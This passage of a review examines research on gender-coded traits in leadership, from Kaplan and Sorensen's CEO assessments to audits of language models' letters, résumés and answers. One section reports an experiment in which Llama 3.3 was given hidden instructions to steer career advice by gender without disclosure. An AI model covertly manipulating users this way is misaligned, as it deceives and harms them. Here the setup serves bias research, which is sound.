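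Later work with the same firm's data adds to the objection. In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2017) examined more than 2,600 assessments for various executive jobs and found that the candidates who got the jobs had better interpersonal skills than the average candidate. In the abstract of a 2016 version, they combined this finding with the 2012 results and concluded that boards "overweight interpersonal skills" when they hire chief executives. In the 2017 abstract, they suggest only that such skills are important in selection.

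Hansen, Sadun and others (2021) studied job descriptions and found that companies increasingly ask for chief executives with social skills, such as listening and empathy. In *Have CEOs Changed?* (2024), Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen examined 4,939 ghSMART assessments from 2000 to 2019 and found no increase in these skills among the people companies hired. After the 2008 financial crisis, the average candidate for chief executive was less interpersonal and more focused on execution than before.

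### Replies to the objection

The traits associated with success are less masculine than the word "execution" suggests. For buyouts they included efficiency, organisation, keeping commitments, persistence, taking the initiative, high standards and holding people accountable. Few people would think of organisation or reliability as especially male. In their introduction, Kaplan and colleagues list aggressiveness among the significant traits, but in their detailed results its p-values run from 0.10 to 0.19, above the usual threshold of 0.05. ghSMART also defined "aggressive" mildly, requiring a forceful stand "without being overly abrasive".

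The samples are also small. The most precise measure of success was the investors' own judgment, and the analysis of individual traits in buyouts had that measure for about 32 chief executives. Among them, 93% of those with the top grade for efficiency succeeded, against 50% of the rest. A handful of different outcomes would change these percentages considerably.

Selection could hide the value of communal traits. Only people who got or kept the job had results to study, and companies prefer candidates with good interpersonal skills. If poor listeners got the job only by being exceptional at something else, those who became chief executives would do well, and listening would look less useful than it is. Kaplan and colleagues discuss a related problem, that certain companies may choose certain types of leader. They doubt that this explains their results, since struggling companies seem more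 likely than promising ones to want decisive action, but they had no experiment to rule it out.

How Kaplan and colleagues defined success also matters. Besides the investors' verdicts, they looked for successes such as a profitable sale of the company or a stock market listing, and failures such as bankruptcy or the removal of the chief executive. Their broadest measure added press coverage and later financing. These measures are reasonable for an investor, but someone who asks a chatbot how to be a good leader may also care whether employees stay, learn or dread coming to work, which the data don't cover.

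Other research links communal behaviour to good results. Koenig and colleagues discuss transformational leadership, in which leaders inspire, mentor and empower people. They regard mentoring and empowering as closer to the feminine role, and cite a 2004 meta-analysis by Judge and Piccolo as evidence that the style is effective. Vial and Napier likewise report that it is associated with better morale and performance. But the style combines inspiration with support, so its success doesn't prove that warmth alone helps.

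A leader can also have both kinds of trait. In the 2012 data, the correlation between the execution and interpersonal scores was only 0.10, so one score barely predicted the other. Plenty of the candidates had the combination that leaders are advised to have when they are told to be both persistent and willing to listen.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from men. Women made up about 5% of the candidates for chief executive in the 2017 study. Among the executives assessed, Kaplan and Sorensen found no large differences between men and women in general ability, in the balance between execution and interpersonal skills, or in two other groups of traits. But women were less likely than men with the same scores to become chief executives later. The agentic traits in these studies are therefore masculine only by stereotype, at least among people already close to a top job.

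Comparing how well men and women lead cannot settle the matter either. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) summarises a 1995 meta-analysis by Eagly and others, which found the sexes equally effective overall. Men received better evaluations in male-dominated settings, and women did in fields such as education. Men and women could be equally effective because they use the same traits or because different traits work equally well.

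The 2012 study gives the invented answer little support as advice for startups. Venture-backed companies are the closest match, and among them the execution score had no link with success. Taking the initiative helped, but Kaplan and colleagues speculate that persistence, which the answer recommends, may be less valuable in a small company, whose head has too many tasks to get stuck on one. Venture-backed chief executives with higher grades for teamwork did worse, which is a defence for leaving teamwork out. The data therefore support omitting communal traits more than they support the agentic traits in the answer, although both comparisons rest on a few dozen to a little over a hundred companies from one period.

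### Three possible standards of balance

Whether an answer is balanced depends on what it ought to contain, and there are at least three ways to decide.

| Standard | A balanced answer would contain | An evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mention | As many communal traits as agentic ones | An agreed list of traits of each kind |
| Research evidence | The traits that go with success, and the settings where they do | Good studies and a choice of what counts as success |
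| Range of expert opinion | The main views of leadership, roughly in proportion to their support | A survey of experts or of what they have written |

Equal mention of agentic and communal traits is the easiest standard to check, and the closest to the balance that Cheryan and Markus favour for workplaces. The startup answer would fail it. However, an accurate answer about buyout companies that gave more space to execution would also fail, while an answer that padded four relevant agentic traits with four communal ones would pass. The result also depends on which traits the evaluator classes as agentic. An evaluator who included "competent" would find a masculine slant in many answers that an ordinary reader would consider neutral.

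The main attraction of a standard based on research evidence is that it would allow an uneven answer. But the answer would have to specify which companies it covered, because findings on the traits of good chief executives differ between buyouts and venture-backed companies. Ideally, it would also indicate how strong the evidence was. The startup answer would fail because it claims research support for its list of traits without any such qualification.

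Experts disagree about leadership. Kaplan and Sorensen mention the management writer Jim Collins, who describes great chief executives as both resolute and modest, and a 2007 article by George and others that recommends lasting relationships together with self-discipline. They also cite Jeffrey Pfeffer, who dismisses much of this literature and argues that leadership "is not about winning popularity contests". A fair summary would include both positions. Agrawal and colleagues propose a similar standard for matters of opinion, and here too an evaluator would have to estimate how common each view is. An estimate based on job descriptions would probably give more weight to social skills than one based on the people companies hire.

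The research standard suits questions about what makes companies succeed, and the range of opinion suits questions about what people want from a leader, but many users ask something in between. Checking for equal mention is best used as a quick way to find answers that may need a closer look, since unequal mention alone doesn't show that an answer is biased.

### What slanted text does to people

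Koenig and colleagues describe experiments in which women watched television commercials, some of which showed stereotyped women. Those who had seen the stereotypes were less interested in leading a group task afterwards, unless the researchers also told them that studies had found no sex differences in leadership. Some women who encountered the masculine stereotype of leaders became more confident and led better, as if to prove it wrong, while women who already doubted their ability to lead tended to do worse. Because these reactions are opposite, an average across all the women could hide both.

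Han and colleagues tested wording closer to that of chatbot answers, although it described AI managers. In one experiment, 1,157 people played an online puzzle game and learned that an AI manager would award a bonus to the best player. Some read that the manager tackled challenges confidently, argued assertively for its ideas and took the initiative. Others read that it was cautious, gave in to opposition and preferred guidance. People rated the agentic manager as the better leader, though the description explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings. Calling the manager "she", "he" or just "the manager" made no detectable difference. The agentic description was more flattering in another way, since it also mentioned strong problem-solving. No version described a warm or supportive manager, so the experiment doesn't show how readers would respond to communal traits.

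*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about language models. The researchers tested whether a model's gender bias carries over into what its users write. They gave each of 123 undergraduates, 89 men and 34 women, a short biography of an imaginary student and had them write a career plan of at least 200 words for that student. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Participants wrote in a laboratory where no other AI tools were available.

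One group wrote without AI and the others worked with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The neutral group's model had hidden instructions to suggest careers based on experience and skills. The biased group's model had hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones, without disclosing it. Beforehand, Hossain and colleagues had the model write 400 plans about men and 400 about women under each set of instructions.

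A classifier labeled each sentence as agentic or communal. The agency gap is the average share of agentic sentences in texts about men minus the average share in texts about women. Another measure was how often the recommended job matched the stereotype for the person's gender. A job counted as a match if over 60% of American workers in it were of that gender.

| Who wrote the plans | Agentic share, men | Agentic share, women | Agency gap | Stereotyped job |
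|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, neutral instructions | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 | 35% |
| Model, biased instructions | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 74% |
| Students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Students with the neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Students with the biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

The bias carried over into the students' writing. Students who used the biased model described women in clearly less agentic terms than either of the other groups did, while their texts about men hardly changed. The agency gap was about twice as large as among students without AI but smaller than in the model's own plans, so the students passed on only part of the bias. The change in recommended jobs was just as clear. For women, 70% of the plans written with the biased model suggested a typically female job, compared with 15% of those written with the neutral one.

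Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a carefully configured neutral model may reduce people's own stereotyping, but the evidence for this is weaker. The agency gap was 0.117 for students without AI and 0.032 for those with the neutral model, but most of that drop came from less agentic texts about men. The texts about women were nearly the same in both groups. The difference between 45% and 39% in stereotyped jobs could easily be due to chance.

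None of the students who used the biased model reported anything unusual about its suggestions, and on average they thought it had influenced them slightly less than the neutral group thought its own model had. They had little chance to notice the bias, because each of them saw only one biography. A plan that sends a woman into a typically female job may look sensible until someone compares it with the plan for a man with the same history. Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can unknowingly absorb stereotypes in this way. However, they measured the essays and not the students' beliefs, so the students may just have kept some of the model's wording.

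The experiment used one model, one university course and instructions designed to produce bias, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Other studies that Hossain and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one from 2026, biased predictive text made people's stories more stereotyped, but suggestions that went against the stereotype did not offset the stereotypes that people wrote anyway. A 2023 study of students writing in German found no bias in their texts, probably because the AI assistant they used had shown none.

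All this concerns differences between groups, and the neutral model showed almost none, with an agency gap of only 0.019. Yet its career plans recommended typically male jobs to 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women. The imaginary students' experience may have suited them to such jobs, and the classification of jobs as male relied on American figures. If neither explains the result, the model favoured typically male jobs for men and women alike, which the agency gap could not have revealed.

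## What models say about leaders

The most direct way to check whether real models write like the invented startup answer would be to ask many of them an open question such as "What makes a good leader?" and count the agentic and communal traits in their answers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Researchers have given models other tasks, such as naming leaders, picking traits from a list, judging claims about managers, describing real chief executives and writing scripts, and have found a masculine lean in some but not all of them.

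### Open questions about leadership

An early audit came close to the direct check. Toby Newstead, Bronwyn Eager and Suze Wilson, of the University of Tasmania and Massey University, studied what an AI tool wrote about good and bad leaders. *Research reveals AI bias* (2023), a news item on the work, gives the title of their journal article as *How AI can perpetuate—Or help mitigate—Gender bias in leadership*. The university's press release, available as Scimex's *AI bias against women in leadership revealed*, reports three results:

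- The tool gave no examples of women leaders until the researchers asked for some.
- When it did name women, it was far more likely to present them as bad leaders than it was with men.
- The texts consistently described men as strong, courageous and competent, and often described women as emotional and ineffective.

The tool left women out before anyone had mentioned gender, which is a sign of one-sidedness. But this result concerns the people the tool named, not the traits it recommended. A tool that took its examples from history would also name mostly men, though probably not only men. The contrast between strong men and emotional women is a difference between groups, which paired prompts would have measured more precisely.

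The press release doesn't identify the tool or give the number of answers. Any tool from 2023 is several generations older than the models people use now, so the audit is mainly of historical interest.

*Inclusive Leadership in the Age of AI* (Singh, Schulte im Walde and Keplinger, 2025) is the closest recent study of free writing about leadership, though it had a different purpose. In the study, 253 working leaders wrote short daily plans for making their teams more inclusive. Seven models then did the same task, and each prompt gave one leader's ethnic background, age, gender and rank. In one sample plan, the leader intends to praise a team member's technical achievements at that day's meeting.

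This task asks for communal behaviour, so the answers can't show whether a model would include it unprompted. Singh and colleagues compared the plans on length, readability, similarity, sentiment and emotion, but not on agentic and communal traits. All seven models scored between 0.108 and 0.117 on ROUGE-L, one of the study's measures, even though their average plan length ranged from about 70 words to more than 400.

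### Choosing traits and judging claims

Li Hongfei, Cao Xian, Xu Qingyu and Zhu Ruoqing tested a question similar to the startup question in *Detecting gender stereotype biases against women entrepreneurs in large language models*. Li teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, whose business school describes the experiments in *Does AI perpetuate the boy's club in startups?* The researchers asked ChatGPT to describe successful entrepreneurs using a list of eight traits. Four were masculine-coded (dominance, forcefulness, aggressiveness and assertiveness) and four feminine-coded or close to it (warmth, sensitiveness, emotiveness and expressiveness). ChatGPT consistently chose assertive, expressive and warm for both men and women.

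So there was no group difference, and ChatGPT's two-to-one split was as balanced as a choice of three traits can be. This makes it weaker evidence for the "slight preference for feminine traits" that Li describes. Three of the four masculine options were also rather unpleasant, and the people in Vial and Napier's study likewise wanted leaders without masculine faults such as arrogance. The options did not include the milder agentic traits in the invented answer, such as decisive, confident and analytical, which ChatGPT might have preferred to warmth.

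In further experiments, the researchers had ChatGPT read texts that emphasized masculine traits, feminine traits, both or neither, and then evaluate a business proposal without being told the founder's gender. It showed little sign of undervaluing feminine traits. When it evaluated real business ideas from Reddit, it gave higher marks to those written in a warmer, more collaborative style.

The result changed when ChatGPT had to act as an investor, weigh personality traits alongside detailed business ideas and calculate an investment score. It then favoured assertive pitches that embraced risk. Li's explanation is that the model treats a formula as a mathematical exercise and doesn't "realise" that gender is involved. Alternatively, the word "investor" may lead the model to imitate training text about investors' tastes. CUHK Business School gives no model version, sample size or effect size,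 so it is hard to tell how strong the preference was. Such a preference would have little support in data from Kaplan and colleagues, which showed no link between execution skills and success at venture-backed companies.

In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge the statement "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers" and the same statement with the genders swapped. Each model judged each statement 30 times in each of 12 languages, giving 720 answers per model. Another model graded the answers from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with 0 for refusals and neutral replies.

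Guey and colleagues conclude that all ten models preferred female managers, and that the models rejected male superiority more strongly than they endorsed female superiority. Their figures support a more modest conclusion. To combine the two statements into one score, they reversed the sign for the statement about female managers, so a negative number always favours women. The table restores the original sign, so a negative number always means disagreement.

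| Model | "Male managers tend to be more effective" | "Female managers tend to be more effective" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | -2.00 | -0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -1.82 | -0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | -1.80 | -0.85 |
| Kimi K2 | -1.79 | -0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | -1.72 | -0.94 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | -1.34 | -0.77 |
| Mistral Large | -1.21 | -0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | -1.17 | -0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | -1.15 | +0.09 |
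| GLM-4.7 Flash | -0.94 | -0.34 |

Nine of the ten models disagreed with both statements. GPT-5.2 strongly disagreed that men are more effective and disagreed less strongly that women are. Its combined score is (-2.00 + 0.98) / 2 = -0.51, which Guey and colleagues report as the strongest preference for women in the study. They describe weaker disagreement with the statement about women as partial endorsement of female managers, although it is still disagreement.

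Llama 4 Maverick is the exception because its answers about female managers average close to neutral. Its published overall score is -0.39, but its two separate scores imply -0.62. The overall entry matches Mistral Large's exactly, so it is probably a copying error.

For most of the models, the lean towards women is a difference in how firmly they disagreed with each statement. Judges are also most likely to differ when grading firmness. When a second judge regraded 600 answers from the whole project, it matched 96% of the labels, and the mismatches were over how strongly an answer took a side, not which side it took. But the lean is unlikely to be an accident of grading, because it appears in all ten models and all 12 languages. Rejecting both statements also agrees with the 1995 meta-analysis that found men and women equally effective as leaders overall.

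*BiasLab* tests for a group difference by using two statements that differ only in the order of the genders. Neither statement mentions a trait, so a model could reject both and still describe every good manager as tough and decisive.

### Descriptions of real chief executives

For *How The Story Gets Told*, Russell Reynolds Associates worked with EqualVoice, an initiative of the media company Ringier that measures how media portray women. In the second half of 2025, they collected free-text answers from five OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models to eight questions about each of 183 chief executives. The questions covered topics such as what the person was best known for, their leadership style and any controversies. The sample consisted of women who ran, or had recently run, companies in major share indexes, and a similar number of men from the same indexes and a similar mix of industries.

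The project collected 8,096 answers. One round of questions would have produced 183 × 5 × 8 = 7,320, and the report doesn't explain the difference. EqualVoice's software flagged 2,647 instances of possible bias. Reviewers at Russell Reynolds Associates read these and confirmed 1,447, of which 94% concerned women. They sorted the confirmed instances into four categories, and the table gives each category's share.

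| Category | Examples | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered job labels | "Female CEO", "woman leader" | 38% | None |
| Exceptionalism or tokenism | "Shattering the glass ceiling" | 29% | Under 1% |
| Gender-stereotyped traits | Nurturing, emotional | 27% | 5% |
| Personal life overshadowing the job | Irrelevant mentions of a spouse or family | 1% | 1% |

The firm describes the 1,447 instances as 18% of all outputs. If some answers contained several instances, the share of answers with any bias is below 18%. If half the answers were about women, there was roughly one instance for every three answers about women and one for every 47 about men.

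The gap is too large to dismiss, but the first two categories, which account for about two thirds of the instances, were almost bound to produce one. Writers rarely call anyone a "male CEO", and only women can be described as the first woman to run a bank. Russell Reynolds Associates accepts that such firsts may be true but objects to making them the main reason for admiring someone. That objection is reasonable, but applying it requires judging the emphasis in each case.

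The trait category is more relevant to what models present as good leadership. It contains about 390 instances about women and 70 about men. The examples in its definition are all feminine-coded (nurturing, empathetic, collaborative and emotional), and the definition excludes neutral leadership descriptors. A reviewer could easily treat "decisive" or "competitive" as neutral, and would then not count a description of a man as decisive. The audit therefore tests for differences between groups and can't detect whether a model emphasizes the same masculine-coded traits for everyone. A model that called all 183 executives decisive and competitive and nothing else might have received a perfect result.

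Reviewers read only what the software had flagged, so the total leaves out any bias it missed, and nobody knows how much that was. EqualVoice built the software for news media, and if it recognizes stereotypes of women better than stereotypes of men, the figure of 94% is too high. The women who run large companies have also had different careers and press coverage from the men in the sample, so some of the contrast may come from real differences in their careers or from how journalists wrote about them.

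Both organizations have a commercial interest in the subject. Russell Reynolds Associates sells help with choosing and developing leaders, and the report recommends EqualVoice's software to companies that use language models. The counts may still be correct, but this interest is a reason to want them repeated independently, with reviewers who read a random sample of all the answers.

One piece of advice in the report could even make descriptions more one-sided. The report suggests replacing a woman's name with a male peer's and checking whether a sentence about, say, empathy now seems out of place. Deleting such sentences removes a difference between groups, but it also removes a communal trait from the description. If editors did this for every woman, descriptions of men and women would match, but all of them would emphasize agentic traits over communal ones. Editors could avoid this by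 adding communal traits to descriptions of men where the facts support them.

### Associations beneath the wording

Russell Reynolds Associates also advises companies to check for uneven grammar, with verbs such as "scaled" and "acquired" for men and adjectives such as "nurturing" for women. Research on language in general gives this idea some support. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) examined the gender associations of more than 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 models that represent text as vectors.

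The method starts with five pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she". Subtracting the feminine vector from the masculine one in each pair and averaging the results gives a direction from feminine to masculine. Each word or phrase then receives a score for how far it lies in that direction. Verbs averaged 0.18 standard deviations towards the masculine side, adverbs 0.22, and phrases built around a verb 0.39. Nouns for physical things averaged 0.12 towards the feminine side.

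Abstract terms also leaned slightly masculine. A term's masculine score had an average correlation of -0.17 with how concrete people considered it, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Among terms for acts of communication, "crying" and "whisper" were at the feminine, concrete end, and "justify" and "vindicate" were at the masculine, abstract end.

Leadership is an abstract idea, and advice about it uses many verbs, so an answer could lean slightly masculine even apart from the traits it names. But the average for all verbs doesn't show where individual verbs such as "listen", "support" and "encourage" fall. Adjectives, the usual form of trait words, did not lean masculine on average. Most of the 12 models are older systems such as word2vec and BERT, or models that only produce vectors, and none is a current chatbot.

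Guilbeault and Desikan examined word associations that other researchers had collected from Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Mistral model. Each model had given the first three words that came up for about 10,500 cue words. More abstract cues produced more masculine replies, with average correlations of -0.22, -0.18 and -0.14. The average for people who did the same task was -0.18, so the models were about as biased as people in this respect. These associations may be a source of one-sided emphasis, but nobody in the study asked a model about leaders.

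### Why the task changes the result

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 12 occupations, such as doctor, engineer and legislator, and ten household activities. In the direct task, the models answered a question about who most often performs each role in a given country. In the writing task, prompts that did not mention gender asked them for material such as a film or podcast script about an American, Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian person in that role.

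The direct answers of the five general-purpose models correlated closely with the views of 695 people in the four countries, with an average correlation of 0.81. In the writing task, the same models cast more men. Scores moved 0.72 points towards men on a scale from -2 (male) to +2 (female), and the shift was statistically significant in six of the eight models. The scripts had close to three men for every woman, the ratio that earlier research had found in film and television. Outside the United States, the shift was clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba but small and not significant in English.

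Free writing doesn't always favour men, however. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that stories written by ten models had too many female characters across occupations. Kazemi and colleagues cite this result and add that the jobs still followed the stereotypical order, with fewer women in the most "male" jobs. They also found that telling a model to avoid bias could make it cast too many women. Scripts and stories are both free writing, so the choice of genre, language and jobs evidently matters too. Neither study counted the characters' traits.

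A similar gap appears when models act as agents, playing a part and making decisions in it. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-4o showed significant bias in only one of 12 cases when questioned directly, but when agents based on it acted out the scenarios, their behaviour differed by social group in 11 of the 12. The cases covered several attributes besides gender. The gap did not appear in the case most relevant to work, a choice of career path by gender, where the agents' behaviour did not differ significantly.

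In an older experiment on leadership, reported in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (2024), agents with men's and women's names had to appoint a project leader. With GPT-4 they chose a man every time, and with two weaker models they did so 60% of the time. Two of the candidates were men, so chance alone would have produced a fair number of male leaders, and 60% is much weaker evidence of bias than 100%. The experiment found a difference in how often men and women were chosen, but the agents' stated reasons for choosing men, their understanding of the project and attention to detail, were not especially masculine.

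Models reject a stereotype in one task and reproduce it in another, possibly because of how they were trained. Developers train models to avoid sexist statements, such as the claim that male managers are better. That training may have less effect on requests that don't mention gender, such as those for a script or an investment score. None of the studies examined the training itself.

When ChatGPT chose "warm", it was choosing from a list of traits that the researchers had supplied. In an open answer, the model has to raise the subject unprompted, so an open question is the only one of these formats in which the omission in the startup answer could occur. The same model could pick warmth from a list, reject both claims about managers and still write the startup answer without contradicting itself.

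Another likely reason is that a model writing a script has to choose a gender for each character. Suppose that 70% of the engineers in its training texts are men. When asked who does the job, it can accurately answer "mostly men". But if it picks the likelier gender each time it writes a script, every engineer will be a man. Kazemi and colleagues tested whether the finer scale for direct answers had created the shift, and about three quarters of it remained when they used the same three categories for both tasks. That test doesn't rule out an effect of repeatedly choosing the likelier gender.

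The same thing could happen with traits. If articles about startups mention decisiveness somewhat more often than empathy, a model that lists only three traits might name agentic ones like decisiveness nearly every time. Its answers would then be more one-sided than the articles it was trained on.

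## Gender-coded words in letters, interview answers and résumés

Researchers have counted traits mostly in reference letters, biographies, interview answers and résumés, which are written about a particular man or woman or in that person's voice. These texts contain many trait words, and their wording can affect careers. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites research that links communal terms in human-written recommendation letters to less favourable hiring decisions. The studies rely mainly on word lists, psychological dictionaries and sentence classifiers, which could also score an answer that mentions no gender.

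### Word lists, dictionaries and classifiers

The simplest tool is a list of words for each kind of trait. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) used ten entries for agentic traits, including "ambitio", "confiden" and "outspoken", and twelve for communal traits, including "caring", "sympath" and "warm". Many entries are stems, so "confiden" matches both "confident" and "confidence".

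To compare texts about men with texts about women, Wan and colleagues calculated an odds ratio. The odds of an agentic word are the number of agentic words divided by the number of all other words. Suppose that texts about men contain 40 agentic words in every 1,000 and texts about women contain 25:

- odds for men = 40 / 960 ≈ 0.0417
- odds for women = 25 / 975 ≈ 0.0256
- odds ratio = (40/960) / (25/975) ≈ 1.63

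A ratio above 1 means agentic words are more typical of the texts about men, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. The ratio doesn't show how common the words are. If both sets of texts had only a tenth as many agentic words, the ratio would still be about 1.60.

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists often use, checks every word of a text against ready-made dictionaries and reports the percentage of words that match each one. The current version has 117 word categories, on topics such as power, achievement, politeness and risk, according to Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*. Researchers can also add their own dictionaries. Mao and colleagues added four from an earlier study, including an agentic one with words such as "confident", "leader" and "solved", and a communal one with words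 such as "compassionate", "humble" and "well-liked". A 300-word letter with six words from the agentic dictionary scores 2% on it.

A classifier labels whole sentences instead of single words. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, built the one that later studies have used:

1. They took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one twice, once in agentic and once in communal language.
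2. Two people labeled the results independently, and the researchers removed ambiguous sentences. This left 3,724.
3. They trained BERT, an older language model, on most of these sentences and tested it on 373 others. It labeled about 92% of them correctly.

Wan and Chang report that word lists reached only 47% accuracy on the same test. Of the 373 test sentences, 174 were communal, so labeling every sentence communal would give 46.65%, exactly the accuracy reported for the word lists. The method evidently did this, perhaps because it found few listed words and fell back on one label. The comparison therefore shows that the lists missed most of the relevant wording, but not how accurate they are when they find a word.

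The classifier would probably score below 92% on ordinary text. GPT-3.5 had rewritten the test sentences to be clearly agentic or communal, but a sentence such as "She joined the department in 2019" is neither. The classifier has no neutral label, so it labels even these sentences agentic or communal.

The agency gap is the classifier's average agentic share for men minus that for women. Random mistakes make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If the classifier labels 92% of both agentic and communal sentences correctly, the share it measures is 0.92 × the true share + 0.08 × (1 − the true share), so a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.4. A false gap could arise only if the mistakes depended on gender, for example if the word "she" made a communal label more likely. Researchers can check for this by swapping the pronouns in a finished text and classifying it again.

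Some newer studies, such as *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), have an LLM judge score the wording instead.

### The first studies of letters and interview answers

Wan and colleagues began with 120 letters that ChatGPT wrote for Kelly or Joseph from only a name, gender, age and occupation. The odds ratio, male to female, was 1.18 for agentic words and 0.91 for communal words. On longer lists of masculine and feminine words, the ratios were 1.25 and 0.85. All four ratios match the stereotypes, but the sample was small and had only one name for each gender.

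In a larger test, the prompts included biographies adapted from Wikipedia, with names and pronouns changed so that the same biography could describe a man or a woman. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters, half about men and half about women, and the letters about men had a significantly higher share of agentic sentences. Wan and colleagues reported the test statistic, 10.47, but not the shares. For samples of this size, that statistic corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small.

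They used an earlier classifier that later scored only 66% on Wan and Chang's test. Its frequent mistakes would have made any real gap look smaller, so the true difference may have been larger.

The individual words were less stereotypical than the paper's title suggests. The ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters about men included "humble", "generous" and "kind", as well as "proud" and "reputable". The adjectives for women included "warm" and "emotional", but the nouns most typical of letters about women included "force", which is on the agentic word list.

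Kong and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Claude model write job applicants' answers to five common interview questions. The prompts covered 60 jobs and used popular men's and women's names. They compared the answers on 51 LIWC measures. Answers under men's names scored higher on power, achievement, risk and analytical language, and answers under women's names scored higher on emotion, politeness and references to people.

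Fifty-one measures, three models and five questions give 765 possible comparisons, and a few dozen of them would be significant at the usual threshold by chance alone. But most measures leaned the same way in all three models, which chance would not explain. They also leaned the same way whether the question asked about strengths or weaknesses. Kong and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had described strengths in both cases.

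The answers also varied by job, with more language of power for business and finance and more words for social behaviour for health care and teaching. In some fields men's and women's answers differed too, but much of the pattern applied to both genders. An applicant for a finance job would therefore get help sounding powerful whether the name was male or female, which is closer to one-sided emphasis than to a group difference.

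### The language agency benchmark

Wan and Chang used their classifier in a benchmark of 5,400 prompts that ask for a biography, a professor review or a reference letter. Each prompt gives the person's name, race and gender, plus either an age and occupation or a university department, and the model invents the rest. They tested GPT-3.5 (as ChatGPT), a small Mistral model and a small Llama 3 model. For comparison, they also ran the classifier on existing texts. The table gives the share of agentic sentences, rounded to whole percentages, and the agency gap in percentage points.

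| Text | Writer | Men | Women | Agency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | People | 69% | 64% | 5.1 |
| Biography | ChatGPT | 43% | 38% | 4.2 |
| Biography | Mistral | 58% | 52% | 5.4 |
| Biography | Llama 3 | 56% | 52% | 4.3 |
| Professor review | People | 79% | 78% | 0.9 |
| Professor review | ChatGPT | 36% | 33% | 3.3 |
| Professor review | Mistral | 44% | 40% | 4.1 |
| Professor review | Llama 3 | 41% | 36% | 5.8 |
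| Reference letter | Earlier models | 57% | 55% | 2.3 |
| Reference letter | ChatGPT | 58% | 53% | 4.7 |
| Reference letter | Mistral | 53% | 48% | 5.4 |
| Reference letter | Llama 3 | 60% | 55% | 4.7 |

Wan and Chang's published gaps are twice the differences in agentic share, because they subtract the communal share from the agentic share before comparing men with women. Every sentence that isn't agentic counts as communal, so a one-point difference in agentic share becomes a two-point gap. In ChatGPT's letters, the agentic share exceeds the communal share by 15.8 points for men and 6.5 for women, a gap of 9.3 points.

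All nine model results are biased in the same direction. Wan and Chang also conclude that models are more biased than people, but the table supports this clearly only for professor reviews. For biographies, two of the three models had a smaller gap than human writers. Reference letters had no human comparison because Wan and Chang could not find a public collection of human letters. They instead used letters that models had written from detailed biographies for the 2023 study.

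The share of agentic language varied much more by writer than by gender. Students' reviews of professors were nearly 80% agentic, while the models' reviews were between 33% and 44% agentic. Compared with the students, the models used far more communal language for both men and women, the reverse of the startup answer. The agency gap doesn't measure this difference. Part of it may come from the lack of a neutral label, since a student's complaint about exams has to be counted as either agentic or communal.

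Race made a difference too. Llama 3's reviews of White male professors were 44% agentic and those of Black female professors 30%.

Wan and Chang also tried adding an instruction to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". They warn that such instructions can worsen bias, and their combined scores for race and gender got worse for two of the three models. For gender alone, the gap shrank in seven of the nine cases. In one of those seven, ChatGPT's professor reviews, the gap also reversed, and women's reviews became more agentic than men's.

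In Llama 3's letters, the gap between men and women fell from 4.7 to 3.4 points with the instruction, but the agentic share rose from 60% to 68% for men and from 55% to 64% for women. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would see less bias and miss that the letters had become more one-sided for everyone.

### Newer studies with conflicting results

Three studies from 2026 used newer models, and only one of them found a clear difference in agentic and communal wording.

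In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 write German résumés from 30 real, anonymous questionnaires. They paired each questionnaire with 40 names, half of them male, to get 1,200 résumés from each model. Counts of agentic and communal words, based on German word lists, showed no consistent difference between the résumés for men and women.

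A simple program could often identify the gender of the name from the other words in the résumé. Leininger and colleagues trained it after removing names and personal details and replacing feminine job titles such as "Beraterin" (female consultant) with the basic form "Berater". On résumés from questionnaires not used in training, the program was right 83% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 88% for Gemini and 67% for the middle-sized Qwen model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

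The best indicator of gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. GPT-4o-mini used "Fachmann" more for men, and Gemini sometimes used "Profi" for them. The models may have been avoiding the feminine form "Fachfrau". Neither "Fachkraft" nor "Fachmann" is agentic or communal, so a trait count would miss this difference. Qwen also used "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented) more for men, which fits the stereotype.

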